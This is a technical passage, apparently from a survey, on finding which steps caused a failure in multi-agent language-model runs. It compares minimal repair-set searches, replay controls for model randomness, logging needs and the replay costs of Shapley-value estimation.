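|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | fails | something in 5 to 8 is necessary |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | succeeds | drop 7 and 8 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | fails | keep 6 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} | succeeds | drop 5 |
| {6} | fails | something in 1 to 4 is necessary |
| {1, 2, 6} | fails | 3 or 4 is necessary |
| {1, 2, 3, 6} | succeeds | drop 4 and keep 3 |
| {3, 6} | succeeds | drop 1 and 2 |

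Both methods return only one minimal repair set, even if others exist. If the failure were conjunctive, so that correcting either step 3 or step 6 was enough, delta debugging would return {3} after four tests without finding {6}.

The original 1999 version of delta debugging takes only seven tests in the overdetermined example. It searches each half while keeping all corrections in the other half in place. But this shortcut can fail when there are several repair sets. Suppose two teams of agents work on the task, and the run succeeds if either team gets the right answer. The first team made errors at steps 3 and 7, and the second at steps 4 and 6, so the family of repair sets is {{3, 7}, {4, 6}}.

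The 1999 version finds that correcting step 3 is enough in the first half when steps 5 to 8 are corrected, and that correcting step 6 is enough in the second half when steps 1 to 4 are corrected. It therefore returns {3, 6}, but correcting only those two steps leaves each team with one error. Zeller warns that the result may not be minimal in such cases but writes that it still produces the outcome under test. This example shows that it may not produce that outcome.

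The 2002 version returns {3, 7} and QuickXplain returns {4, 6}, and both sets work. The set QuickXplain returns depends on the order of the steps, because Junker designed the algorithm to take preferences into account. A developer could use this to list the easiest repairs first.

### When an extra repair does harm

These shrinking methods guarantee a minimal repair set only if the repairs have a property Zeller calls monotony. Applied to repairs, monotony means that if one set of repairs makes the run succeed, every set that contains it does too.

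Errors that cancel out violate this assumption. Suppose three solvers report the populations of three towns. Solver A's figure is 300 too low, solver B's is 300 too high and solver C's is 500 too low. The total is 500 too low. Correcting only solver C's figure makes the total right, because the other two errors cancel. If we also correct solver A's, the total is 300 too high.

| Corrected reports | Error in the total |
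|---|---|
| None | −500 |
| C | 0 |
| A and C | +300 |
| B and C | −300 |
| A and B | −500 |
| A, B and C | 0 |

If QuickXplain first separates A from the other two, it tests {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. All four fail, so it returns all three corrections, although C alone would have been enough. Delta debugging finds {C} in this example because it also tests small sets. But Zeller and Hildebrandt guarantee only that no single correction can be dropped from the result. The set {A, B, C} also meets that condition, because dropping any one correction makes the total wrong, even though dropping both A and B makes it right again.

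GCJR doesn't need this assumption. It tests small repairs first, so it would find {C} and skip the pairs that contain it. A developer may want a different repair, though, because {C} leaves solvers A and B wrong, and their errors may not cancel out next time. A score for each town would reveal those errors.

Language models probably do not generally satisfy the assumption. In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) use delta debugging to shorten the descriptions that a coding agent uses to choose among sets of instructions, called skills. They assume that adding a clause to a sufficient description never makes the agent choose wrongly. Their full method, which also shortens the instructions, raised the quality of the agents' work by 2.8%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the removed text had distracted the model. If so, extra text can do harm even when it is correct. The experiment tested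 instructions for coding agents, not repaired steps, but a longer corrected message could have a similar effect.

Some combinations of repairs may also be inconsistent. For example, a corrected report could refer to a file that exists only if another step is also corrected. Similarly, applying half of the changes to a program may produce code that doesn't compile. Zeller and Hildebrandt therefore allow a test to be "unresolved", neither a success nor the original failure, and respond by trying smaller changes to sets that are known to work. Unresolved tests are the main reason the search can become slow. In the worst case, it takes n² + 3n tests for n steps, or 88 tests for eight steps.

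### From one repair set to the whole family

Engineers faced the same problem with faulty machines and circuits. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, points out that a faulty system can have several competing diagnoses, and gives a method for computing all of them. The method starts from conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, given how the system should behave and what it did.

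At least one component in each conflict must be faulty. A hitting set is a set that contains at least one member of every conflict. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) states that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts.

In an agent run, the smallest sufficient sets of the NESS test correspond to conflicts, and minimal repair sets correspond to diagnoses.

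Delta debugging can find either kind of set. Shrinking the faults that remain in a failed run gives a minimal sufficient set, while shrinking the corrections gives a minimal repair set. The search on the Mozilla page shrank the faults, so it found only one menu tag, which formed a sufficient set by itself. A repair would have had to deal with the other sufficient sets as well.

Reiter's method finds the whole family by building a tree. It takes one conflict and makes a branch for each member. If repairing that member does not resolve the failure, it finds another conflict among the remaining components and branches again. It tries all repairs of one size before moving to the next, so it finds the small ones first, and it can skip any branch that contains a repair already known to work.

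In the vote with four wrong answers out of five, votes 1, 2 and 3 are enough for a wrong majority, so the tree starts with a branch for each. After correcting vote 1, votes 2, 3 and 4 still form a wrong majority. Correcting any one of these as well restores success, which gives {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. The branch for vote 2 adds {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and the branch for vote 3 adds {3, 4}, for a total of six minimal repair sets.

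Unlike GCJR, Reiter's method can find repair sets of any size, including the ten sets of three votes when all five votes are wrong. But it assumes a logical description of the system and a program that can prove whether a set of components conflicts. Language-model agents have no such description, so a series of replays would have to replace each proof.

The connection between conflicts and repairs also holds only if extra repairs do no harm. In the example with three towns, each solver's error alone would make an otherwise correct total wrong. The sufficient sets therefore include {A}, {B} and {C}, so a hitting set must contain all three solvers. Yet correcting only solver C gives the right total.

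### FALAT's decisive step set

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026), a method for reading failure logs, also defines its target as a set. This "decisive step set" is a smallest set of active steps whose correction would produce the expected output, with later steps free to adapt. A step is active if the agent makes a decision in it instead of just passing information on. The set is {A, B} for the overdetermined census failure and either {A} or {B} for the conjunctive one, so the definition requires finding only one smallest repair, not all of them.

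In practice, FALAT searches for a single step, which Rafi and colleagues say is partly to match the labels in Who&When. A language model first describes how the task should have gone, without seeing the intermediate steps. It then summarises the log at three levels of detail, marks suspicious steps and labels how they depend on one another, such as whether a later step builds on an earlier mistake, corrects it or introduces a new one.

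FALAT keeps up to three candidate steps. For each, the language model judges whether correcting that step alone would have led to the right answer, and FALAT chooses the earliest candidate that passes. It then compares the chosen step with the steps up to two places before and after it. FALAT doesn't replay the run or test candidates together. If both solvers report old figures, an accurate judge would therefore reject both reports as candidates, because correcting only one would not fix the answer.

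Conjunctive failures could also cause errors in the final comparison. FALAT labels a step "contributing" rather than decisive if it affects the run but isn't enough by itself to cause the failure. Every fault in a conjunctive failure fits this description, even though correcting any one of them would rescue the run.

On Who&When, FALAT found the labelled step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated runs with the model MiniMax 2.5, and in 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones with DeepSeek V3.2. When Rafi and colleagues reran CHIEF, the graph-based method described earlier, on the same models, it reached 37.3% and 10.3%. But CHIEF's paper reports almost the same scores as FALAT's when CHIEF has no access to the correct answers, so FALAT's advantage depends on how well the rerun reproduced CHIEF. With MiniMax 2.5 on both subsets, FALAT's average is about 40%, well below DeFA's.

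A developer may not need an exact match. On the hand-crafted runs, FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 picked the labelled step in 25.9% of cases and a step within five of it in 53.4%. But each run has only one labelled step, so none of these scores can show whether FALAT would find a decisive set of two or more steps. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be less precise when errors interact across several steps.

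## What does the randomness of language models do to these tests?

Language models generate text partly at random, so a failed run may succeed on the next attempt without any repair. Suppose solver A reports an old figure and the aggregator, which usually checks the year, skips the check. This failure is conjunctive because it requires both errors. A developer rewords solver A's report but leaves the old figure in it, reruns the aggregator and gets the right total. The new wording may have helped, or the aggregator may have happened to check the year this time.

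To find out whether rewording a report helped, the developer needs a control, which is a replay from the same point with the original report. If seven of ten replays succeed with the original report and eight of ten succeed with the new wording, the difference is only 10 percentage points and could be due to chance.

*ReplayRCA* includes such a control for single agents and calls it a paired placebo. It scores a proposed repair by taking the success rate of five continuations after the replacement action and subtracting the success rate of five continuations after the agent's original action. The environment is deterministic, and the software checks that every earlier observation matches the record byte for byte before it changes anything. Differences among continuations of the same action therefore come from the agent's model.

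### Unchanged replays that succeed

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, ran this control on real multi-agent systems without planted faults. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro marked steps with local errors that it classified as not deciding the outcome on their own. For each of seven combinations of system and task, the researchers took 50 failed and 50 successful runs. They restored each run at a marked step and continued it with either the original step or Gemini's correction.

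The first three rows of the table use multiple-choice exam questions, the next two mathematics problems and the last two research tasks.

| System and benchmark | Failed runs rescued, unchanged | Failed runs rescued, repaired | Difference in points (95% interval) | Successful runs that succeeded again, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) | 98.0% |
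| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) | 100.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) | 96.3% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) | 82.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) | 89.3% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) | 36.7% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) | 40.2% |

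On GSMPlus, replaying the failed runs unchanged rescued 42.1% of them. Without this control, the repairs would seem to have rescued about half of the failures, when they may have added nothing. In a separate test in the same paper, MathChat answered about 80% of GSMPlus problems correctly, so many of the recorded failures may have been unlucky runs on problems it usually solves.

A successful run can also fail when replayed. When Magentic-One repeated the later part of a successful GAIA run, it succeeded again only 36.7% of the time. A test that adds a fault to a successful run therefore needs a control replay without the fault too. Otherwise, failures that would have happened anyway will look like effects of the fault.

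The large gains on MMLU show that the repairs helped, but not necessarily because they removed the marked error. Some runs used a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, so Gemini's corrections may also have added better reasoning or even the answer, even though the prompt told Gemini to fix only the marked error. Having Gemini rewrite a step that has no error would show how much its rewriting helps by itself.

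Gemini had classified none of these errors as decisive on its own, yet correcting them one at a time turned nearly half of MetaGPT's failures into successes. Such a classification, made from the log, is therefore weak evidence that a failure has several causes. Huang and colleagues never corrected two errors together, so their results don't show how often errors acted jointly.

### A repair or a lucky rerun?

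*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with a recording system called SymTrace, which saves every model reply and tool result. During a replay, SymTrace restarts the agents, feeds them the saved results up to a chosen point, and then lets them run live. If a request before that point differs from the recorded one, SymTrace stops the replay.

The researchers ran three multi-agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures without planting any faults. In each run, human annotators marked the earliest step where someone could have acted on an error that led to the failure. All runs used the model deepseek-v4-flash at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its highest-scoring token.

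They first measured how often the same failure returned when nothing was repaired, using a language model to compare the failures. It returned in 67.97% of complete reruns and 80.78% of replays from the marked step. It returned in all three attempts for 41.42% of runs when they were rerun completely and for 52.43% when they were replayed.

The recorded history was identical in every replay, so the remaining differences came from what happened afterwards or from mistakes by the judge. In one case, three replays gave three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because of too many requests. Replay's advantage over a complete rerun was larger when SymTrace reused more of the history, rising from 9.8 percentage points with two or three recorded events (71% of cases) to 25.7 points with nine or more.

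They then compared ways of repairing the failures.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rerun without guidance | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Complete rerun, asked to reflect on the old answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Complete rerun with general criticism | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay with a general prompt at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay with a general prompt at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
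| Replay with a specific prompt at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

In the last method, fixed rules and a language model checked for symptoms such as repeated actions or unresolved tool errors. The agent then sampled the suspicious step again, using a prompt that described the evidence. One such attempt repaired almost three times as many failures as three complete reruns.

Reflection and criticism did no better than starting again, which suggests that their few successes were mostly luck. A rerun can also give the accepted answer without fixing the original error. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. No attempt found the necessary data, but one rerun gave the accepted answer of 30% from general knowledge of the weather. Of 54 runs that had succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three reruns.

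The experiment still lacks the control needed to measure the effect of the specific prompt. The replays from random and last steps used a different step and also told the agent to recheck its work, so neither was an unchanged replay. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of choosing a better step from the benefit of a better prompt. Their unchanged replays don't show whether the task succeeded, because they measured only whether the same failure returned, and a run that avoids that failure can still fail in a new way.

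The prompt for the complete reruns may also have put them at a disadvantage by discouraging the agents from looking for evidence. It asked for only the final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed. Even so, chance recovery was 6.90% here and 42.1% on GSMPlus, so developers need to measure it separately for each system and type of task.

### Redrawing one step redraws the later ones

Randomness causes another problem when the intervention is a redraw. Suppose the planner writes a progress note that no agent reads, and solver A then reports an old figure. Solver A makes this mistake in three redraws out of ten, and nothing else goes wrong. If a developer redraws the note and lets the run continue, solver A also writes its report again, and seven runs out of ten succeed. The note seems to have an effect of 0.7, although it has no influence on the total and the improvement comes entirely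 from redrawing the report.

To deal with this, *Causal Agent Replay* takes each step in turn, keeps the earlier steps as recorded, redraws that step and everything after it several times, and calculates a confidence interval for the change in the failure rate. It then picks the last step whose interval excludes zero, the "point of commitment", after which trying again no longer rescues the run. In the example, redrawing solver A's report helps but redrawing the aggregator's sum does not, so the rule correctly picks solver A's report. The rule also found the decisive middle step in a synthetic three-step program.

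But the rule picks only one step, even when a failure has several causes. In the conjunctive failure with the old figure and the skipped check, it picks the aggregator's step because that comes last, although correcting solver A's report would also have prevented the failure.

In the overdetermined failure, suppose solver A reports first and each solver gives an old figure in three redraws out of ten. Redrawing only solver B's report never helps, because solver A's old figure remains. Redrawing solver A's report also redraws solver B's, and both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The rule therefore picks solver A's report only because it came first.

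### Three effects of the same step

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, analyses the problem with a synthetic program of four steps. Each step produces 0 or 1:

1. An irrelevant step draws 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. A retrieval step, which looks up information, also draws 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. Another irrelevant step does the same.
4. A tool call copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value.

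The outcome is the average of the retrieval's value and the tool call's value. If we treat the outcome as the severity of a failure, the recorded run has the maximum severity, 1, because both values are 1. A negative effect means that redrawing the step makes the failure less severe on average.

Mahale compares three ways of continuing a run after redrawing a step. Later steps can use fresh randomness, as in *Causal Agent Replay*. They can respond to the change using the same random numbers as in the recorded run, a technique called common random numbers. Or they can keep their recorded values, which gives the direct effect of the redrawn step.

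| Redrawn step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness kept | Later steps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 1 also redraws the retrieval, so step 1 and the retrieval each have an effect of −0.50. Mahale proves that their effects are equal in every run of this program, so more replays would not help distinguish them.

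With the original randomness, redrawing step 1 changes nothing else, and its effect is 0. Redrawing the retrieval still changes the tool call, because in this run the tool call's random number makes it copy the retrieval's output. The retrieval and the tool call are then both 0 half of the time, so the average severity falls by 0.50.

If the tool call is held at 1, redrawing the retrieval lowers the average severity by only 0.25, which is the retrieval's direct effect. The other 0.25 comes from the retrieval's influence on the tool call. But when the redrawn retrieval is 0, the program produces a tool call of 1 only one time in ten, so the direct effect depends on a combination that rarely occurs.

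A matched control that keeps the step under test and redraws only the later steps can also remove the confound, even with fresh randomness. Compared with this control, Mahale's figures give 0 for both irrelevant steps, −0.45 for the retrieval and −0.05 for the tool call. This needs no extra replays, because the control for one step is the same as redrawing from the next step onward.

### When a decisive step has no effect

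Keeping the original randomness can make a decisive step seem irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the tool call's random number makes it take the opposite of the retrieval's value. One value is then 0 and the other is 1, so the severity is 0.5 whatever the retrieval produces. Redrawing the retrieval in these runs has an effect of exactly 0, although the retrieval's direct effect still has a size of 0.25.

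The effect is exactly zero only because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its size in such a run would be 0.1. This is still much smaller than the direct effect of 0.3, so partial cancellation can also hide a step's influence.

An effect can also be zero because redrawing the step gives the same value every time, which would happen if the tool call always copied the retrieval. Mahale therefore recommends considering how often the redraws changed the step when interpreting a zero effect.

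Mahale ran *Causal Agent Replay*'s rule on 60 random runs of the program, and it chose the tool call every time. With the original randomness kept, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of those runs. The rule finds the last point where trying again could change the outcome, which a developer may need to know to add a final safeguard. A developer who wants to improve the source of the information may instead need the comparison with the original randomness, which finds the step whose own value made the biggest difference in that run.

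Neither method is designed to find joint causes, and Mahale leaves interactions between steps out of the analysis. We can illustrate this by correcting one fault at a time in the census failures. Suppose solver A reports before solver B, each solver gives an old figure in three out of ten redraws, and the aggregator skips its check equally often. The table shows how much each correction lowers the probability of failure compared with an unchanged control.

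| Failure and correction | Fresh randomness | Original randomness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined, correct solver A's report | 0.7 | 0 |
| Overdetermined, correct solver B's report | 0 | 0 |
| Conjunctive, correct solver A's report | 0.3 | 1 |
| Conjunctive, correct the aggregator's check | 1 | 1 |

If the replay keeps the original randomness, removing one step gives the same zeros and the same double count as in a deterministic program. With fresh randomness, the overdetermined failure looks as if solver A alone had caused it, because solver B often corrects its own mistake.

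### Reusing the same random numbers

Preserving the original randomness is harder with a language model than in Mahale's program. Setting the same seed, the starting value for a random number generator, is not enough. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves preserving the randomness to future work because it is difficult once the contexts differ.

A random number generator normally produces its numbers in sequence, so if a corrected message is one token longer than the original, every later choice receives a different number. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in epidemic simulations, where one extra infection can change the random numbers for unrelated events. The solution there is to calculate each number from the identity of the event. For agents, Mahale proposes calculating it from the run, the step and the replay number.

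When a message changes, the model may choose a different token even with the same random number. The possible tokens sit in a row between 0 and 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, and the model chooses the one where the number lands. If the changed message makes an early token more likely, the boundaries of later tokens move, and the same number may land on a different token.

Mahale tested reusing the random number on artificial probability distributions that shared 82% of their probability. The best possible method chooses the same token in both runs 82% of the time, but reusing the random number did so only 63% of the time with 32 possible tokens and 0.4% with 100,000. The best method needs the probabilities from both runs, so it works only if the original run recorded them. Mahale did not test a real language model, so the rates for one may differ.

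### Why temperature 0 does not give exact replays

Temperature 0 removes the random choice between tokens, but a model on a shared server can still give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from different text, so the answers can diverge further.

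Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. When the researchers used software whose calculations did not depend on other requests being processed at the same time, all 1,000 answers were the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that fixing a seed does not prevent this variation, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

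Providers rarely offer such exact calculations, probably because they are slow. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed them cut the speed of the whole group of requests by 56%. Providers may also send successive requests to different processors (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

A developer can avoid much of this randomness by running a model locally and, as Audita requires, running one replay at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* reports exact replays under these conditions with a fixed seed. For hosted models, the method reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. Mahale recommends measuring how much unchanged replays vary and not reporting any smaller effect.

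### What the record must hold

An ordinary message log may be enough to see what happened, but not to repeat it. Most of the table comes from Mahale's list of what a record needs for causal tests.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps and which earlier outputs each one used | The replay can restore the history before the intervention |
| The full input and output of every step | The developer can change one step and keep the others |
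| The model version, serving software and hardware | A difference may come from the infrastructure |
| How the system derived each random number | Later steps can reuse the original randomness |
| The probabilities from which the model chose | The replay can match the original choices as closely as possible |
| The files, databases and web pages that the agents read | The repaired run can start from the same environment |
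| Which tools have lasting effects | The replay will not send a payment or an email twice |
| A fixed rule for scoring the outcome, without a language model | The judge adds no randomness of its own |

Replaying saved tool results does not restore the environment. SymTrace can return the recorded message that an agent created a file, but doing so doesn't create the file again, so a later agent may fail for a new reason. Luan and colleagues did not exclude such cases from their 536 failures.

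Small details of the setup can also affect the result of a replay. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) describes a procedure that resets the code before each replay and fixes the time zone, language settings and terminal width. The prompt that restarts the agent must also be identical in every version of the test, because the agent reads it. If the developer changes an action, the tool must carry out the new action, because an invented result would be a second intervention.

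According to Mahale, a rule for deriving random numbers adds no overhead if developers include it from the start, but they can't add it to a finished run. The token probabilities take the most storage. Without them, the tests are still possible, but the estimates are less precise.

Mahale wrote the list for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, which requires logging but not this level of detail. The logging duty applies from December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Providers have to keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, so the evidence needed for a replay may be deleted long before the documentation.

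## How many replays does each method need?

The number of replays a method needs depends on how many sets of steps it tests and how often it replays each one. Let n be the number of steps and K the number of replays per tested set. K can be 1 in a deterministic program, but with language models a developer has to replay the same repair several times to estimate how often it works.

The hand-crafted runs in Who&When average 51.6 steps, so the table uses a run length of n = 52. A run of 52 steps has 1,326 pairs, 22,100 triples and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ subsets in all. In the formulas, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j steps from n, q is the largest set size tested, M is the number of sampled orders, and k is the number of steps in the repair set the search finds.

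| Method | Sets to test | With 52 steps | Replays at K = 20 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | n + 1 | 53 | 1,060 | $480 |
| All single steps and pairs | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 1,379 | 27,580 | $12,400 |
| All sets up to size q, with q = 3 | C(n, 0) + … + C(n, q) | 23,479 | 469,580 | $211,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁶ | $4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Shapley values from M = 100 orders | M(n + 1) | 5,300 | 106,000 | $48,000 |
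| QuickXplain, worst case with k = 2 | 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k + 2 | 24 | 480 | $220 |
| Delta debugging, worst case | n² + 3n | 2,860 | 57,200 | $26,000 |

The first three rows include a replay without repairs as a control. The QuickXplain row includes that control and a test with every step corrected.

### What one replay costs

The dollar figures are rough estimates that assume a price of $1 per million tokens for both input and output, so each dollar also represents a million tokens. Prices differ widely between models, and the figures scale in proportion to the price.

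The estimate of tokens per replay is based on the length of the logs. In *Fault Localization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Pachedzhiev, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini read each hand-crafted log once, which took 17,837 tokens on average, or about 343 for each of the 52 steps. Running the system takes far more, because an agent usually rereads the conversation before adding to it. If every agent reads everything so far, the agents read a total of 343 × (1 + 2 + … + 51), or about 455,000 tokens, which the table rounds to 0.45 million.

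The true cost could be higher, because a log may leave out much of what the agents read, such as full web pages. It could also be lower, because some agents read only part of the conversation and providers often charge less for text that their servers have recently processed (cached text). Even with that discount, rereading can be a large part of the cost. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of what agents cost to run, cites a study in which cached text made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost.

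The formulas also assume one replacement for each step. If a developer tries several, the number of replays grows in proportion to the number of replacements for single removal, and with the square of that number for testing pairs.

### Finding one repair set and finding them all

Suppose exactly one of the 52 corrections is necessary and extra repairs never do harm. QuickXplain repeatedly halves the list of candidates, using at most two tests each time. Six halvings reduce 52 candidates to one, so 12 tests are enough, plus two to confirm the failure and the full repair.

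For a run of n steps with k necessary corrections, Junker's worst-case bound is 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k tests. For 52 steps, this gives 22 tests for two necessary corrections, 30 for three and 43 for five. The bound grows slowly with the length of the run. With two necessary corrections, doubling the run to 104 steps adds only four tests, while the number of pairs of steps rises from 1,326 to 5,356.

The search is cheapest for a purely conjunctive failure, where k = 1. In an overdetermined failure, k is the number of faults.

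Listing every minimal repair set can be impractical even when finding one is easy. If 51 solvers vote and all are wrong, correcting any 26 of them restores success. QuickXplain would find one such set in about 100 tests, but there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ of them, too many even to write down.

Exact Shapley values have a similar problem because every set of steps has some weight in the formula, so a single untested set could change the answer. A developer can avoid testing every set only by knowing something about the failure in advance, for example that all votes count equally.

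If an extra repair can do harm, as in the example with three towns, a search may return a set of repairs that contains a much smaller working set. Ruling this out for a set of k repairs requires testing every smaller nonempty subset. There are 2ᵏ − 2 of these, which means 6 tests for three repairs and 1,022 for ten.

Sharma counted the replays each method needed on CausalLoss-Fin, the benchmark of payment programs with planted faults. The programs are deterministic, so one replay per test was enough.

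| Method | Mean replays per episode |
|---|---|
| Last action, or earliest late or missing message | 1.0 |
| Smallest repair set | 2.3 |
| Single-fault repair | 8.4 |
| Agent-only intervention | 70.5 |
| Joint greedy | 78.0 |
| Shapley values | 280.1 |

The search for a smallest repair set needed fewer replays than repairing every fault once, probably because it can stop at the first set that works. It tries small sets first, so its low replay count also depends on the smallest working set being small. In the 320 unplanted episodes with infrastructure loss, no smallest set had more than two messages. Agent-only intervention needed many replays because it tried seven alternative actions at the program's decisions.

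Shapley values were practical to compute here because an episode had 7.6 faults on average and never more than 12, which makes at most 4,096 sets. The number of sets doubles with each additional fault or candidate step. In the simulated workflows of Li and colleagues, it ranges from 64 for 6 candidate steps to 16,384 for 14, so the longest workflows account for most of the mean of 3,285 replays.

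Sharma concludes that a developer who only wants to know what to fix should use the search that needs fewer replays, and that Shapley values are worth the extra replays only when someone needs the loss divided among all the messages. This seems right for deterministic programs. With a language model, every count in the table would be K times as large.

### How many times to repeat each test

If a set of steps has a true failure probability of p, the failure rate in K independent replays has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). This is largest at p = 0.5, where 20 replays give a standard error of √(0.25/20) ≈ 0.11 and a 95% interval of about ±22 percentage points.

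The effect of a repair is the difference between two such rates. Their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single rate. A pairwise interaction combines four rates (both steps as recorded, each repaired alone, and both repaired), so its standard error is twice that of a single rate.

| Quantity | Rates involved | Standard error, K = 20 | Standard error, K = 200 |
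|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Effect of one repair | 2 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Pairwise interaction | 4 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Harsanyi dividend of four steps | 16 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

At p = 0.5, the standard error of an interaction is 1/√K, so an estimate of 0.2 differs significantly from zero at the 95% level if K is at least about 96. But when the true interaction is 0.2, the estimate falls below 0.2 about half the time, so with 96 replays of each set the developer would miss about half of these interactions. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, the developer needs about 196 replays of each of the four sets, or nearly 800 in all.

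That count applies to a single pair chosen in advance. If a developer tests all 1,326 pairs at the 95% level and none of them interacts, about 66 will still appear to interact. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely raises K to about 615, and testing all single steps and pairs then takes about 850,000 replays.

Strong interactions take far fewer replays to detect. In the two census failures, the interaction is +1 or −1, so even K = 20 is enough to determine the sign. Detection takes many replays when two faults only slightly strengthen or weaken each other.

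Identical results still leave some uncertainty. If all 20 replays of a repair fail, putting the observed rate into the formula gives a misleading standard error of 0. The Wilson interval, which *Causal Agent Replay* uses for failure rates, still includes success rates of up to 16%.

Noise also affects searches that decide after each test which repairs to keep. Suppose a sufficient repair succeeds in 80% of replays and an insufficient one in 20%, and the developer decides by the majority of replays. With five replays per test, 5.8% of decisions are wrong, so all 22 decisions in a QuickXplain search are right only 27% of the time. With 15 replays, 0.4% are wrong, and the chance that all 22 are right rises to 91%.

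The developer can check the resulting set with k + 1 further tests, one of the whole set and k that each leave out a different member. These tests should use fresh replays, since the search may have kept the set partly because of lucky outcomes in the earlier replays.

### Sampling random orders

The Shapley value averages a step's effect over all possible orders, so averaging over a random sample of orders estimates it. Castro, Gómez and Tejada developed this approach in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Mann and Shapley had already used the estimator in 1960, according to Jansma's *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026).

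Each order takes n + 1 estimates of v and gives one effect for every step, so a single order covers all 52 steps. All orders share the first and last sets, so if v is deterministic, M orders need at most 2 + M(n − 1) estimates.

Jansma also gives a bound on the number of orders. To have every estimate within ε of the true Shapley value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

M ≥ (r² / 2ε²) ln(2n/δ)

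orders, where r is the width of the range in which a step's effects can lie. He proves this for deterministic values, but the argument also works if each estimate of v is a single fresh replay that ends in success or failure. Each effect is then −1, 0 or 1, so r = 2.

For 52 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the bound gives 1,529 orders, or about 81,000 replays. With 104 steps, it rises only to 1,667 orders, although each order is then twice as long. The bound covers the worst case, and fewer orders are often enough.

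For a fixed number of replays, sampling more orders usually gives a more precise estimate than repeating each set many times. Suppose two faults overdetermine a failure, so that a run fails 90% of the time if either is present and 10% of the time if neither is. With 100 independent orders and 20 replays per set, each fault's Shapley value has a standard error of 0.041. The same total number of replays, spread over 2,000 orders with one replay per set, gives a standard error of 0.013. Repeating a set reduces only the noise in its estimated failure rate, while adding orders also reduces the error from sampling too few of them.

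Jansma tested sampling on a simplified climate model with 14 factors, for which he could calculate the exact values from all 16,384 combinations. The estimates for the two largest factors quickly approached the exact values. The climate model is deterministic, so the test doesn't cover the additional noise from language models.

#### Pairing each order with its reverse

*Causal Agent Replay* pairs each sampled order with its reverse. When two faults jointly cause a failure, one pair gives each fault its exact value of 1/2, whereas two independently sampled orders could both give all the credit to the same fault.

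Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove more generally in *Shapley Values* that if no interaction involves more than two steps, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values of all steps. A deterministic run of 52 steps would then need 104 sets instead of 4.5 × 10¹⁵. But a developer rarely knows in advance that there are no larger interactions.

If four votes are wrong and three are enough for a wrong majority, the third vote to return gets all the credit. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 credits vote 3, and its reverse credits vote 2. Averaging the two orders gives these votes 1/2 each and the others 0, although the true value is 1/4 for all four. Pairing still helps on average. The same vote never gets credit twice in a pair, so the variance is a third lower than with two independent random orders.

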